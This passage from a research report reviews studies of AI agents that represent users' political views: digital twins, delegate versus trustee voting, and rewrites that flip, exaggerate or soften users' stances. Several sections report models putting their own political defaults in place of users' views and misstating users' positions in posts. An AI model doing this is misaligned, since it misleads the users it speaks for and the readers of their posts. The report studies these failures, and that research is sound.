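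Almost any predictions would score well on such a scale. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.20, so the twins were poor at telling who would score higher than whom. Demographics alone gave 0.145, so the 500 answers helped a little.

Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from survey answers, most likely because their questions covered different subjects. Peng and colleagues built their twins mostly from questions about personality, mental ability and economic choices, while Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes partly from answers to other questions about social attitudes. A detailed profile on the wrong subjects may help an agent little more than a sparse one. This is a good reason to interview users about the topic itself, as Habermolt can do before a debate.

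The Swiss platform smartvote is close to ideal in this respect, because candidates for parliament answer dozens of policy questions there so that voters can compare them. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, used the answers of 18 candidates in the 2023 election, three from each of six parties. They trained a separate model for each candidate on 48 yes-or-no answers and tested it on 12 others, one from each topic. In training, the model wrote a short argument before each answer and was rewarded when the answer matched the candidate's. The best version was first trained on example arguments written by another model.

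The researchers scored the results with macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight. Random guessing scores 50. The best model, Magistral 24B, reached 70.7. It scored 66.2 without any training, when the prompt listed the candidate's other answers, so an ordinary agent with a good list of its user's positions could achieve most of the improvement over guessing. The models did better for candidates on the left than for those in the centre or on the right.

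Berdoz and colleagues then placed the candidates and their agents on a political map with a left–right axis and a conservative–liberal axis. The agents moved towards the centre-right on the first axis and the centre on the second, even though most models lean left on questionnaires. Agents of right-wing candidates shifted to the left, while agents of left-wing and centrist candidates shifted to the right and became more conservative. In this report's terms, that is mostly moderation, with some conservative pull.

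Random error may explain part of the moderation, since a yes-or-no answer is always at one end of the scale and errors can only move the average toward the other end. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, an agent that gets 30% of its answers wrong at random averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 where the candidate said yes. Random error less easily explains why agents of centrist candidates moved right. The researchers suspect that the base model caused this shift, because the shift looked much the same when they replaced the example arguments with conservative ones.

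They also retrained the models with every answer reversed, which turned right-wing candidates into left-wing ones. If the models' own bias were the whole problem, they should have predicted the reversed right-wingers as well as the original left-wingers. Their predictions improved, but not by that much, so right-wing profiles may also be harder to learn from these questions. This is still a guess, because the test covered only 18 candidates with 12 questions each.

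In a further test on 21 American survey respondents, who could also answer "neutral", the models did worst on the neutral answers. Together with the X results, this suggests that agents have particular trouble with users who have no firm view. Having no firm view may be the most common position on many issues, and an agent told to keep posting has many chances to misrepresent it.

### Accurate for whom?

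Suppose 80 of 100 users support a new nuclear plant and 20 oppose it. An agent that posted in favour for everybody would be right about 80% of users but wrong about every opponent. A better agent might be right about 95% of supporters and 60% of opponents. Its overall accuracy would be (76 + 12) / 100 = 88%, but it would misrepresent eight opponents as supporters and only four supporters as opponents. Readers would see 84 posts in favour and 16 against. Overall accuracy is high because most users are supporters, but opponents account for eight of the twelve errors.

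In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found unequal accuracy of this kind. Augmented democracy is César Hidalgo's idea that software agents could help citizens take part in far more decisions than they have time for, and give their views on single policies instead of choosing between whole party programmes. The thesis uses 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, made by 267 Brazilians during the 2022 presidential election. Six models trained on half of the participants and predicted the other half's choices from demographic details, including political orientation. The most accurate, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time.

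A cruder method assumes that everyone on the left picks Lula's proposals and everyone on the right picks Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and a rival's, this rule predicted their choice 71% of the time, and every model did so at least 80% of the time. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of the choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the party rule cannot predict. So even a twin with little information about its user can detect preferences beyond party loyalty.

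All six models were nevertheless more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. This remained true when the training data contained equal numbers from each group, so the make-up of the sample can't be the cause. The models were very helpful for estimating what the whole group wanted. When real choices were available from only 5% of participants, adding the models' predictions raised the match with the full group's preferences (R²) from about 30% to about 75%. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that one has to ask whom a twin is accurate for. These twins might be good enough for a city council that wanted a rough ranking of policies, but a conservative without a degree would have good reason not to let one speak for her.

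Better models and richer profiles seem to narrow the gap. Park and colleagues found that accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when predictions used only demographics. The difference fell to 5.2 points with interviews and surveys, which matched the difference in how consistently those groups answered when the researchers asked them again. That is encouraging, but the remaining errors could still point in the same direction even if accuracy were equal across groups.

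### Delegates and trustees

So far the agent's task has been to predict what its user thinks. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should follow her constituents' opinions, as a delegate does, or use her own judgement about what is good for them, as a trustee does. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. James Madison warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

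Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried both roles on 100 invented American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, voted for them on contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the estimates for each option and took the higher total as the vote:

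U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the estimate for the first five years, and α sets how much the future counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model rates a "yes" at 40 for the first period and 70 for each later one, and a "no" at 60 and then 50. If α is 0, only the first period matters and the vote is "no", by 60 to 40. If α is 1, all periods count equally and the vote is "yes", by 390 to 310. The second result rests almost entirely on the model's guesses about the distant future. (The researchers also tried a simpler version with just a short-term and a long-term estimate.)

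When models acting as trustees for voters gave most weight to the long term, their votes on contested policies moved towards what each model favoured when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with the model's own default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The models' defaults on these policies were mostly liberal, so the change mainly affected votes cast for Republicans, whose agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62%. For Democrats, it fell from 92% to 86%. Votes cast for people with incomes under $50,000 also moved much more than votes cast for those earning over $100,000.

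A biography contains many clues about how someone would vote but almost none about how immigration policy will affect her in 25 years. The trustee role therefore leaves a large gap in the profile, which the model fills with its own politics, though nobody told it to. A user could create the same gap by accident if she told her agent to "argue for whatever is best for people like me".

The case for trustees rests on the other five issues, where long-term voting raised Republican profiles' agreement with expert opinion from 68% to 87%. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all five, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that reasons well about a voter's interests from one that just returns to its default. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they approved. The models' return to their defaults is another reason to prefer a delegate for posts in a person's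 own name.

### Judging an agent by the group's decision

Under the "digital representation" standard mentioned earlier, only the group's decision counts, not the agent's words. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, compare the expected value of the outcome when the person takes part with its expected value when the agent does. They repeat the comparison across a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, and take the largest difference. A smaller difference means the agent is a better representative.

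They considered requiring the agent to copy the person's behaviour exactly, but rejected the idea. This requirement is too strong because some features of what people write, such as style, may have no effect on the decision. It is also too weak when applied only to single replies, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion.

Jarrett and colleagues used records of British participants who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers replaced only the criticisms, with ones written by models that could read the person's original opinion. Another model estimated how much participants would agree with the final statements. By its estimates, once the critic models had been trained on other participants'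 criticisms, their versions led to statements about as acceptable to the participants as those based on their own criticisms.

One of their examples shows what such a test can miss. A participant had written that some wealth tax should be mandatory, but that if it was too severe the wealthy would leave and take their money with them. The smaller trained model left out her objection and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which captured "the nuances of the issue well". Whether this affects the score depends on the mediator, and the researchers noticed that theirs tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest. When they replaced only one person in a group, even the untrained models produced fairly similar outcomes. An agent could therefore drop a lone dissenter's objection and still pass the test, because the mediator would have disregarded it anyway.

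A stricter choice of procedures would catch some of these failures, since the definition uses the worst case in the set. The definition fits public posting less well. An argument on a housing forum usually ends without a decision, and the user cares partly about what her neighbours now believe about her. One could count those beliefs as part of the outcome, but then her reasons and tone would start to matter, and the agent would have to get them right too. Jarrett and colleagues built their agents to simulate decisions, not to replace people in them. They accept that the strongest test of a representative is whether the person endorses it, which their experiment did not measure.

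## How stance changes when a model writes the post

An agent can correctly record that its user mildly opposes a new nuclear plant and still write a post that makes her opposition sound firmer or weaker than it is, or even turns it into support. Two studies from 2026 tested this writing step on its own. In one, models edited texts that people had written. In the other, models wrote arguments from a position on a five-point scale. Neither study used personal agents with profiles, and software scored nearly all of the results.

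### Editing people's posts

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models rewrite texts on 13 contested topics, from abortion to school uniforms. Some texts were tweets from a 2016 collection, and the models were asked for an improved, more engaging or more polished version. The rest were single sentences from web pages, which the models had to turn into posts. The instructions told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For each topic, the researchers used up to 200 texts in favour and 200 against, so that a surplus of supporting texts couldn't be mistaken for a shift caused by the models. Each model answered each request five times. Eight were open models, mostly small ones, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

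The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for human texts known to be in favour, did the same for texts known to be against, and checked which average a new text's list was closer to. The final score combined five models, gave more weight to the more accurate ones, and put about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the web sentences on the correct side.

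If x is the score of the original text and y is the score of the model's version, the bias is

β = y − x

In one tweet about feminism, a user joked that trying to make the world better for everyone apparently made them ugly. The tweet scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B replaced the joke with a statement that the user was proud to be a "vocal advocate for equality", and its version scored 0.965, so the bias was 0.965 − 0.704 = +0.261. One supporter's tweet isn't enough to tell pull from exaggeration, so the researchers estimated pull as the average bias across posts from both sides.

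With Gemma 3 12B, this average pointed towards "in favour" on every tweet topic except atheism. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) write in the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, that different models tended to push in similar directions: towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

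The score measures how confidently the software places a text on one side, not how strongly the writer feels. A calm post that states its position plainly can score higher than a furious one that is hard to follow. But if the models had only made muddled posts clearer, supporters' scores would have risen and opponents' scores would have fallen, which would look like exaggeration and couldn't produce a pull.

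The researchers also checked the scoring by giving Gemma 3 12B a range of political identities, in steps from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. The bias moved as expected, and the pull in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the identity became more conservative. This makes the scores more believable, and it suggests that persona files that tell an agent to have opinions could also shift the stance of its posts.

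### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis leaves out every edited post that ended up on the opposite side from the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted her. That makes sense for a button labelled "improve my post", but when an agent posts without review, the user has no chance to reject the edit. The appendix that includes these posts is therefore more relevant to such agents. It also gives the clearest numbers by topic, shown here for two of the nine models as percentages of the posts that started on each side.

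| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion (web sentences) | 2.2 | 43.5 | 2.2 | 18.6 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
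| Abortion (tweets) | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Minimum wage | 1.8 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Cloning | 2.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| School uniforms | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

Gemma turned 61% of its rewrites of anti-feminist tweets into support for feminism. The main analysis leaves out rewrites that switched sides, so it uses fewer than half of Gemma's rewrites of those tweets. Including the missing posts doesn't change the direction of the bias on any topic enough to alter the researchers' conclusions, because most of them switched in the direction the model already favoured. But excluding them removes the largest shifts and can make a model look less biased than it is. Qwen3-8B, for example, showed little bias outside feminism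 in the main analysis, yet it turned 22% of climate-sceptical tweets into supportive ones and only 3% the other way.

GPT-5.6 Luna switched the stance of far fewer posts than Gemma did, which suggests that newer commercial models do better, but about one in five of the posts it wrote from arguments against gun control supported gun control. Larger models weren't reliably better. The larger Llama and Gemma models switched fewer anti-feminist tweets than their smaller versions, but the larger Qwen model switched more.

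Some of the switches seem to happen because the model misread the post. One tweet mocked a United Nations account for worrying about ice cracking in summer. It described this as "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B treated the alarm as sincere and ended its version with "#ClimateAction". An agent whose profile identified the user as a climate sceptic would probably have interpreted the joke correctly, so the switch rates for short, sarcastic tweets may overstate the problem for agents with a good profile. Sarcasm is less likely to explain the switches in the web sentences about gun control.

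Some of the switches must also be scoring errors. The software misclassified about 18% of the human tweets on feminism. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), a similar embedding-based score agreed only moderately with human ratings and was noisier for messages that doubted human-caused climate change. But errors could explain the feminism result only if nearly all of them went in one direction, which could happen if the software scored a friendly, polished style as support. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend collecting human ratings of the edited posts, which would show whether this happened.

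### The model's own opinion, and the exception of atheism

The pull may come from models moving posts towards their own opinions. To test this, the researchers had each model complete the sentence "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored the answer as they had scored the posts. Across the combinations of model and topic, they found a moderate positive correlation between the stated opinion and the bias, which suggests that a model's own view influences its edits. But there were exceptions, and the researchers conclude that asking a model what it thinks probably isn't enough to predict how it will change its user's writing.

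Atheism shows this most clearly. The models spoke favourably about it, but most of them moved posts against it. One user's post, which argued that God is impossible because miracles are impossible, scored 0.838. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a warning that calling miracles impossible limits "God's power", which scored 0.171. When a user wrote that Jesus wasn't real, Gemma 3 12B produced a post about how his story still inspires people.

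These examples suggest that part of the pull comes from politeness. Many atheist tweets attack religion, and a model that tries to make a post more appealing may drop the attack, even though the attack was the point. The tweets about politicians give rough support for this explanation. Tweets about Clinton switched from against to for more often than the reverse with all nine models, and so did tweets about Trump with seven of the nine, although some of those differences were under a percentage point. A purely partisan pull should have hurt Trump. The net gain was still larger for Clinton with every model. The models therefore seem to make posts more favourable to whoever they are about, and somewhat more so for the Democrat. Either tendency misrepresents a user who wants to criticise a politician.

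### Writing from a stance and reading it back

The editing experiment shows whether a post leans further towards one side, but it can't easily separate mild opinions from strong ones. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested strength directly. It used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. A model received a proposition and one stance and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. In a second call, the same model saw only the proposition and the argument, and chose the stance the argument seemed to express. The researchers repeated this 100 times for every stance on every proposition, with nine models, between January and March 2026.

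They recorded the results in a *transition matrix*, a five-by-five grid in which each row is the stance the writer received and each column is the stance the reader chose. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an argument written from stance i is read as stance j, so each row adds up to 1. If the model always preserved the stance, the diagonal entries would all be 1 and the rest 0. The *stance preservation rate* is the average of the diagonal entries, over all five stances and all propositions:

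SPR = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5

A reader who guessed at random would score 0.2. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the calculation is

SPR = (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

So GPT-5.4 preserved strong opinions almost perfectly and mild ones hardly at all. The table below groups the entries of its average matrix by type of error.

| Stance given to the writer | Read correctly | Read as stronger, same side | Read as milder, same side | Read as the opposite side | Neutral read as taking a side |
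|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | – | 0.002 | 0.002 | – |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 | – | 0.076 | – |
| Neutral | 0.703 | – | – | – | 0.297 |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 | – | 0.001 | – |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | – | 0.008 | 0.011 | – |

The total loss is 1 − 0.593 = 0.407. Mild views read as strong ones account for about four-fifths of it, or (0.777 + 0.863) / 5 = 0.328. Liu and colleagues call this form of exaggeration polarization. A few odd propositions can't be responsible, because GPT-5.4 preserved "agree" in more than 95% of trials on only one of the 112 propositions, and "disagree" on none.

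No model scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.686, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 0.683 and Llama 4 Maverick at 0.673, while GPT-3.5 Turbo came last at 0.438. The newer GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-4.1, mainly because it was much worse at preserving mild agreement. Exaggeration was the largest error for seven of the nine models. All nine turned mild views into strong ones more often than the reverse, so the reader was not simply confusing the two at random.

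### Flips and lost neutrality

Other errors are rarer for GPT-5.4 but more serious for the user. It reversed 7.6% of the "agree" arguments, so that someone mildly in favour appeared to be against. Some older models did this much more often, with Llama 3.3 70B reversing 29% of its "agree" arguments and Llama 4 Maverick reversing 34% of those meant to disagree strongly. After reading some of the arguments, Liu and colleagues noticed that models had trouble with negation, for example when someone disagrees with a proposal to ban something. Readers also sometimes mistook a cautious argument in favour for an argument against, because it conceded points to the other side.

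Neutral users were affected too. GPT-5.4 classified 30% of the arguments that were supposed to be neutral as taking a side, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1, 69% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 8% for Gemma 3n E4B. Gemma's low rate may partly reflect a tendency to label arguments neutral, since it also classified 32% of its "agree" arguments that way.

### Attempts to fix it

Liu and colleagues tried most of their remedies on GPT-4o mini, which began with an SPR of 0.570. Six of these had little effect, changing the score by at most 0.016. Reversing the order of the reader's five answer options gave 0.584. Shuffling the options five times and averaging the answers gave 0.569, and always taking the reader's most probable answer gave 0.571. Adding three worked examples to both prompts gave 0.573. Having the reader choose a stance in words before giving its letter lowered the score to 0.559. (The paper's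 text gives 0.589, but its table and the five success rates behind it give the lower number.) Asking the writer and the reader to check and revise their own work gave 0.586.

Having the model check its own work, or "reflection", worked a little better on GPT-5.4. The researchers then asked it to check as an impartial third party, and finally let it do a medium amount of reasoning before answering.

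| GPT-5.4 configuration | SPR | Loss from mild views read as strong | "Agree" read as the opposite side | Neutral read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.076 | 0.703 |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 0.283 | 0.192 | 0.699 |
| Reflection as a third party | 0.637 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.721 |
| The same, with medium reasoning | 0.775 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0.607 |

Reflection alone would poorly serve someone mildly in favour of a proposition. It made her argument less likely to sound too strong, but by the second version more than three times as likely to appear to take the other side. Adding reasoning removed nearly all of those reversals and raised the SPR to 0.775. The success rate rose to 0.722 for "agree" and 0.666 for "disagree". However, GPT-5.4 now classified 39% of the neutral arguments as taking a side.

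This large improvement suggests that an agent's owner should let the model reason before it posts. But the researchers didn't test reasoning without the reflection prompt, so the experiment can't show whether reflection still helped. They also increased reasoning for both the writer and the reader, so some or all of the gain could have come from a better reader. In that case, the arguments might have been no more faithful than before.

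### Does the writer exaggerate, or the reader?

The same difficulty affects the main result. When an argument meant to be mild is labelled "disagree strongly", either the writer made it too strong or the reader misjudged it. To investigate this, Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments without AI help. All were about one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned", with 20 for each stance. The researchers treated the most common human answer as the argument's true stance.

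For "disagree", the people read all 20 arguments as mild disagreement, as intended, but GPT-5.4 read all 20 as strong disagreement, so the error was in its reading. For "agree", the error was in the writing. GPT-5.4 was supposed to argue mildly for abandoning AI, but the people read every argument as opposing the idea. One of them begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The neutral arguments had both problems. The people thought 5 of the 20 took a side, and GPT-5.4 classified 13 differently from the human majority.

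The result for "disagree" comes from one unusual proposition, on which GPT-5.4 reversed every "agree" argument, compared with 7.6% on average, so we can't assume it holds for others. If it did, more than half of GPT-5.4's measured exaggeration would come from the reader, because "disagree" contributes 0.863 / 5 = 0.173 of the 0.328. A neighbour who read the post herself would then get the right impression. The human check contains no case of mild agreement turning into strong agreement, so the source of that error remains unknown.

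People find this task difficult too. Individual annotators matched the human majority only 74% of the time, even though their own answers counted towards it, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) used a simpler scale of oppose, neutral and support, and reports that four people all agreed on only 37.5% of 40 statements. In 94% of comparisons, a language model came at least as close to the consensus of three of them as the fourth person did. Models may therefore be adequate judges of which side a text takes but poor judges of how strongly. If so, the reversals in *Stance Drift* deserve more confidence than the exaggeration.

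The instructions may also have made mild opinions hard to express, because writers had to produce an argument without quoting or mentioning the stance option. A person who mildly supports a fuel tax can say, "I'm in favour, though not strongly." Without a phrase like that, 100 words of reasons for the tax can easily sound like strong support, whoever wrote them. The study has no comparison with people given the same instructions, so some of the exaggeration could come from the task. Experiments in which readers rate how extreme AI-written opinions sound, covered in the next section, are more relevant to posts that people read.

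A reader's errors still matter when the reader is a model. Agents read each other's posts on Moltbook, and people ask chatbots to summarise long discussions. In these settings, a mild opinion could reach other people as a strong one even if the user's agent expressed it perfectly.

### Exaggeration is different from a political pull

The propositions in *Stance Drift* have no common political direction. Someone who agrees with a higher fuel tax may be on the left, while someone who agrees with banning casinos could be on either side. The average matrix can therefore show whether a model favours agreement or disagreement, but not whether it favours the left or the right. This measure counts the five stances as +100, +50, 0, −50 and −100. The even spacing is an assumption, and so is placing reversed arguments halfway between the mild and strong stances on the other side.

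On that scale, GPT-5.4 moves a mild supporter from +50 to about +79 and a mild opponent from −50 to about −93. The shifts are +29 and −43, which gives

pull = (29 − 43) / 2 = −7

exaggeration = (29 + 43) / 2 = +36

For people with mild views, the measured drift is mostly exaggeration, with a small pull towards disagreement. Two such users whose real positions are 100 points apart would appear to be about 172 points apart. This could make a discussion look bitterly divided without giving either side an advantage.

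Tsirtsis and colleagues measured average bias, which captures a shift toward one side but not exaggeration of views on both sides. They also started from texts by real people, including jokes and loose wording, while Liu and colleagues started from a label. The two results can both be true of the same agent. It might strengthen every opinion and also favour gun control. It would then greatly overstate the views of gun control supporters, while for opponents the two effects would partly cancel.

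Both studies found that telling a model directly to preserve meaning or follow a stance isn't enough to prevent distortion, and that the amount of distortion depends heavily on the topic and the user's side. Both also found that recent commercial models occasionally reversed the stance completely. These results are less reassuring than those of the Swedish election study, in which models nearly always took the side they were told to take. The difference makes sense because the Swedish requests stated the side plainly and the texts only had to be on that side, while in these two studies the model had to infer the side from a person's text or also get the strength of the stance right.

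### When help makes people more neutral

Another experiment found a shift toward neutrality rather than exaggeration. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. However, participants chose how much to use the model, so the random assignment doesn't rule out the possibility that people without a clear opinion relied on it more.

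What the user provides may explain why the model exaggerated in one experiment and people's essays became neutral in the other. Liu and colleagues gave the model a side and asked it for an argument. A question like "Does money lead to happiness?" specifies no side, so a model will often discuss both. A personal agent could therefore overstate a mild opinion if the user's profile reduces it to "for", and understate the same opinion if the profile only mentions that the user is interested in the subject.

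A complete draft doesn't fully protect the user's meaning either. Abdulhai and colleagues also took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit them. The models changed the meaning significantly even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which turns the student's reason against the cars into one in favor of them, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The student still appears to oppose the cars for now, but more firmly, because the edit also deleted "perhaps".

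## How tone and framing change, and why users approve the result

The two experiments on stance relied mostly on software to read the texts, and the one check against human readers suggested that the software misjudges how strongly a text takes a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human readers in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. In the first three of their five studies, 2,939 British adults wrote political opinions with and without AI help. In two of these studies, other people rated the texts without knowing that AI might have been involved. The writers could edit or reject the AI's version, so the studies measure both how much a model changes a user's text and how much of that change remains after the user reviews it. The models worked as writing assistants and had no stored profile of the user.

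### The same writer, with and without AI

The main study ran in June and July 2025 with 1,501 writers. Each writer considered three propositions about British politics, such as making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, she rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Then Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o wrote its own paragraph based on her rating, her reasons or her paragraph. The writer edited the model's paragraph until it reflected her opinion, and chose which version she would rather use to explain her view to someone.

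A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, including how extreme the writer's opinion seemed and how angry and educated the writer seemed. About ten people read each paragraph. Every writer produced both versions, so each comparison is between two texts by the same person on the same proposition. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been much less informative, since the two groups may write differently anyway.

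The main analysis includes the writers' edits. It leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own text, because they would presumably not have sent the AI's version. An agent that posts without review would publish the AI's version in those cases too. The researchers report that the results hold when they include these cases and ignore the edits.

### Firmer opinions in a friendlier voice

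The same people seemed a little over 4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and more than 7 points more confident, when they wrote with AI help. Readers also found the AI-assisted texts clearer (+9.0) and far more informative (+22.7), the largest change on any 100-point scale. The emotional tone became more pleasant, and writers came across as more optimistic (+9.5), more hopeful (+8.9), friendlier (+4.5), less angry (−3.2) and less disgusted (−3.1).

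Stance and tone therefore moved in different directions. If a tenant is furious with her landlord but only fairly sure about rent caps, her agent might publish a cheerful post that supports them without reservation. Readers would overestimate her commitment to the policy and miss the grievance behind it.

The shift in stance is exaggeration, as this report uses the term. The study used equal numbers of propositions that fit left-wing and right-wing views, but the main article doesn't report results for each side separately. The average therefore can't show whether the models also pulled people to the left or exaggerated conservatives more than socialists. In any case, a measure of extremity would miss a pull to one side that involved no exaggeration.

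Readers also pictured a different kind of person when the text was written with AI. The odds that they placed a writer in a higher education category were 5.3 times as high with AI, compared with 4.4 times for income and 4.1 times for being a native English speaker. If half the readers of a writer's own text placed her above a certain level of education, an odds ratio of 5.3 would mean that about 84% of those reading the AI version did. Some users would be glad of this. But an argument about benefit cuts can carry weight because readers can tell that the writer depends on benefits, and a post that sounds like a well-paid graduate loses that weight.

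The writers also became harder to tell apart. On 22 of the 29 qualities, ratings of the AI-assisted texts varied significantly less than ratings of the same people's own texts. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell about 15%, from 24.1 to 20.5.

Switching between the three models would not have helped much. Each model's average distortion across the 20 qualities with 100-point scales was between 8.3 and 8.4 points, and no two models significantly distorted the same quality in opposite directions. However, all three models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study has no results for current models.

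### The less a user supplies, the more changes

Personal agents often work from a few saved notes, so the comparison between input types is especially relevant to them. The figures below give the average size of the change across the same 20 qualities, regardless of direction.

| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Only the writer's rating from 0 to 100 | 10.2 points |
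| The writer's bullet points | 9.8 points |
| A full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 5.9 points |
| A full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.5 points |

When the model worked from a full draft, the change was roughly half as large but still substantial. The averages include welcome changes such as greater clarity, so they don't measure exaggeration alone. Exaggeration was greatest when the model worked from bullet points. In a later study that used only bullet points, writers came across as 7.4 points more extreme.

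One plausible reason is that the instructions asked for the "key reasons" for an opinion. Such a list tends to leave out doubts, so a model that expands it into a paragraph has only one side to work with. An agent's memory notes have a similar form. They could be good enough for the agent to choose the right side, as Park and colleagues' bullet-point summaries were, and still lead it to overstate the case.

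### Different reasons

Models change the user's argument as well as its tone and confidence. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. About half of the 55 people with access to GPT-4o mini let it write much of their essay, while the others used it for information and advice, or not at all. The heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people without AI were more likely to argue from personal experience. Essays written with the model also contained about 50% fewer pronouns, which the researchers interpret as a shift from first-person argument to impersonal prose.

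An agent can change the framing of a post without changing the user's position. A user who opposes a bus lane because her own shop lost customers during the roadworks might get a post about average retail turnover. The post leaves out what happened to her shop, which only she could have added to the discussion.

In the same trial, people who used the model only as a reference wrote essays much like the unaided ones. This is encouraging, but they chose for themselves how much to rely on the model.

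The experiment with 86 student essays on self-driving cars avoids that problem. Each student had revised a first draft after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays in a similar direction. After reading examples, the researchers judged that the models' changes moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

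They also measured how much each revision's vocabulary differed from the draft's, on a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies and higher values mean less overlap. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

One student discussed the arguments for and against the cars at some length before supporting them. GPT-5 mini removed nearly all the objections, and its version concluded that continued investment and deployment were "the responsible course". The essay still supported the cars, but far more strongly. In another essay, Gemini deleted a reference to *Back to the Future* and added that the technology "presents a complex dual potential".

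The two studies seem to disagree about emotion. In one, the models' general revisions contained 37–54% more positive words than the drafts, as expected, but also 24–38% more negative ones, based on a standard list of emotional words. In the other, Röttger and colleagues found that readers saw less anger and disgust. The topics were different, and a word list doesn't account for context, so it may count words like "crash" or "risk" as negative even in a calm sentence. People's ratings are probably a better guide to the tone of a post.

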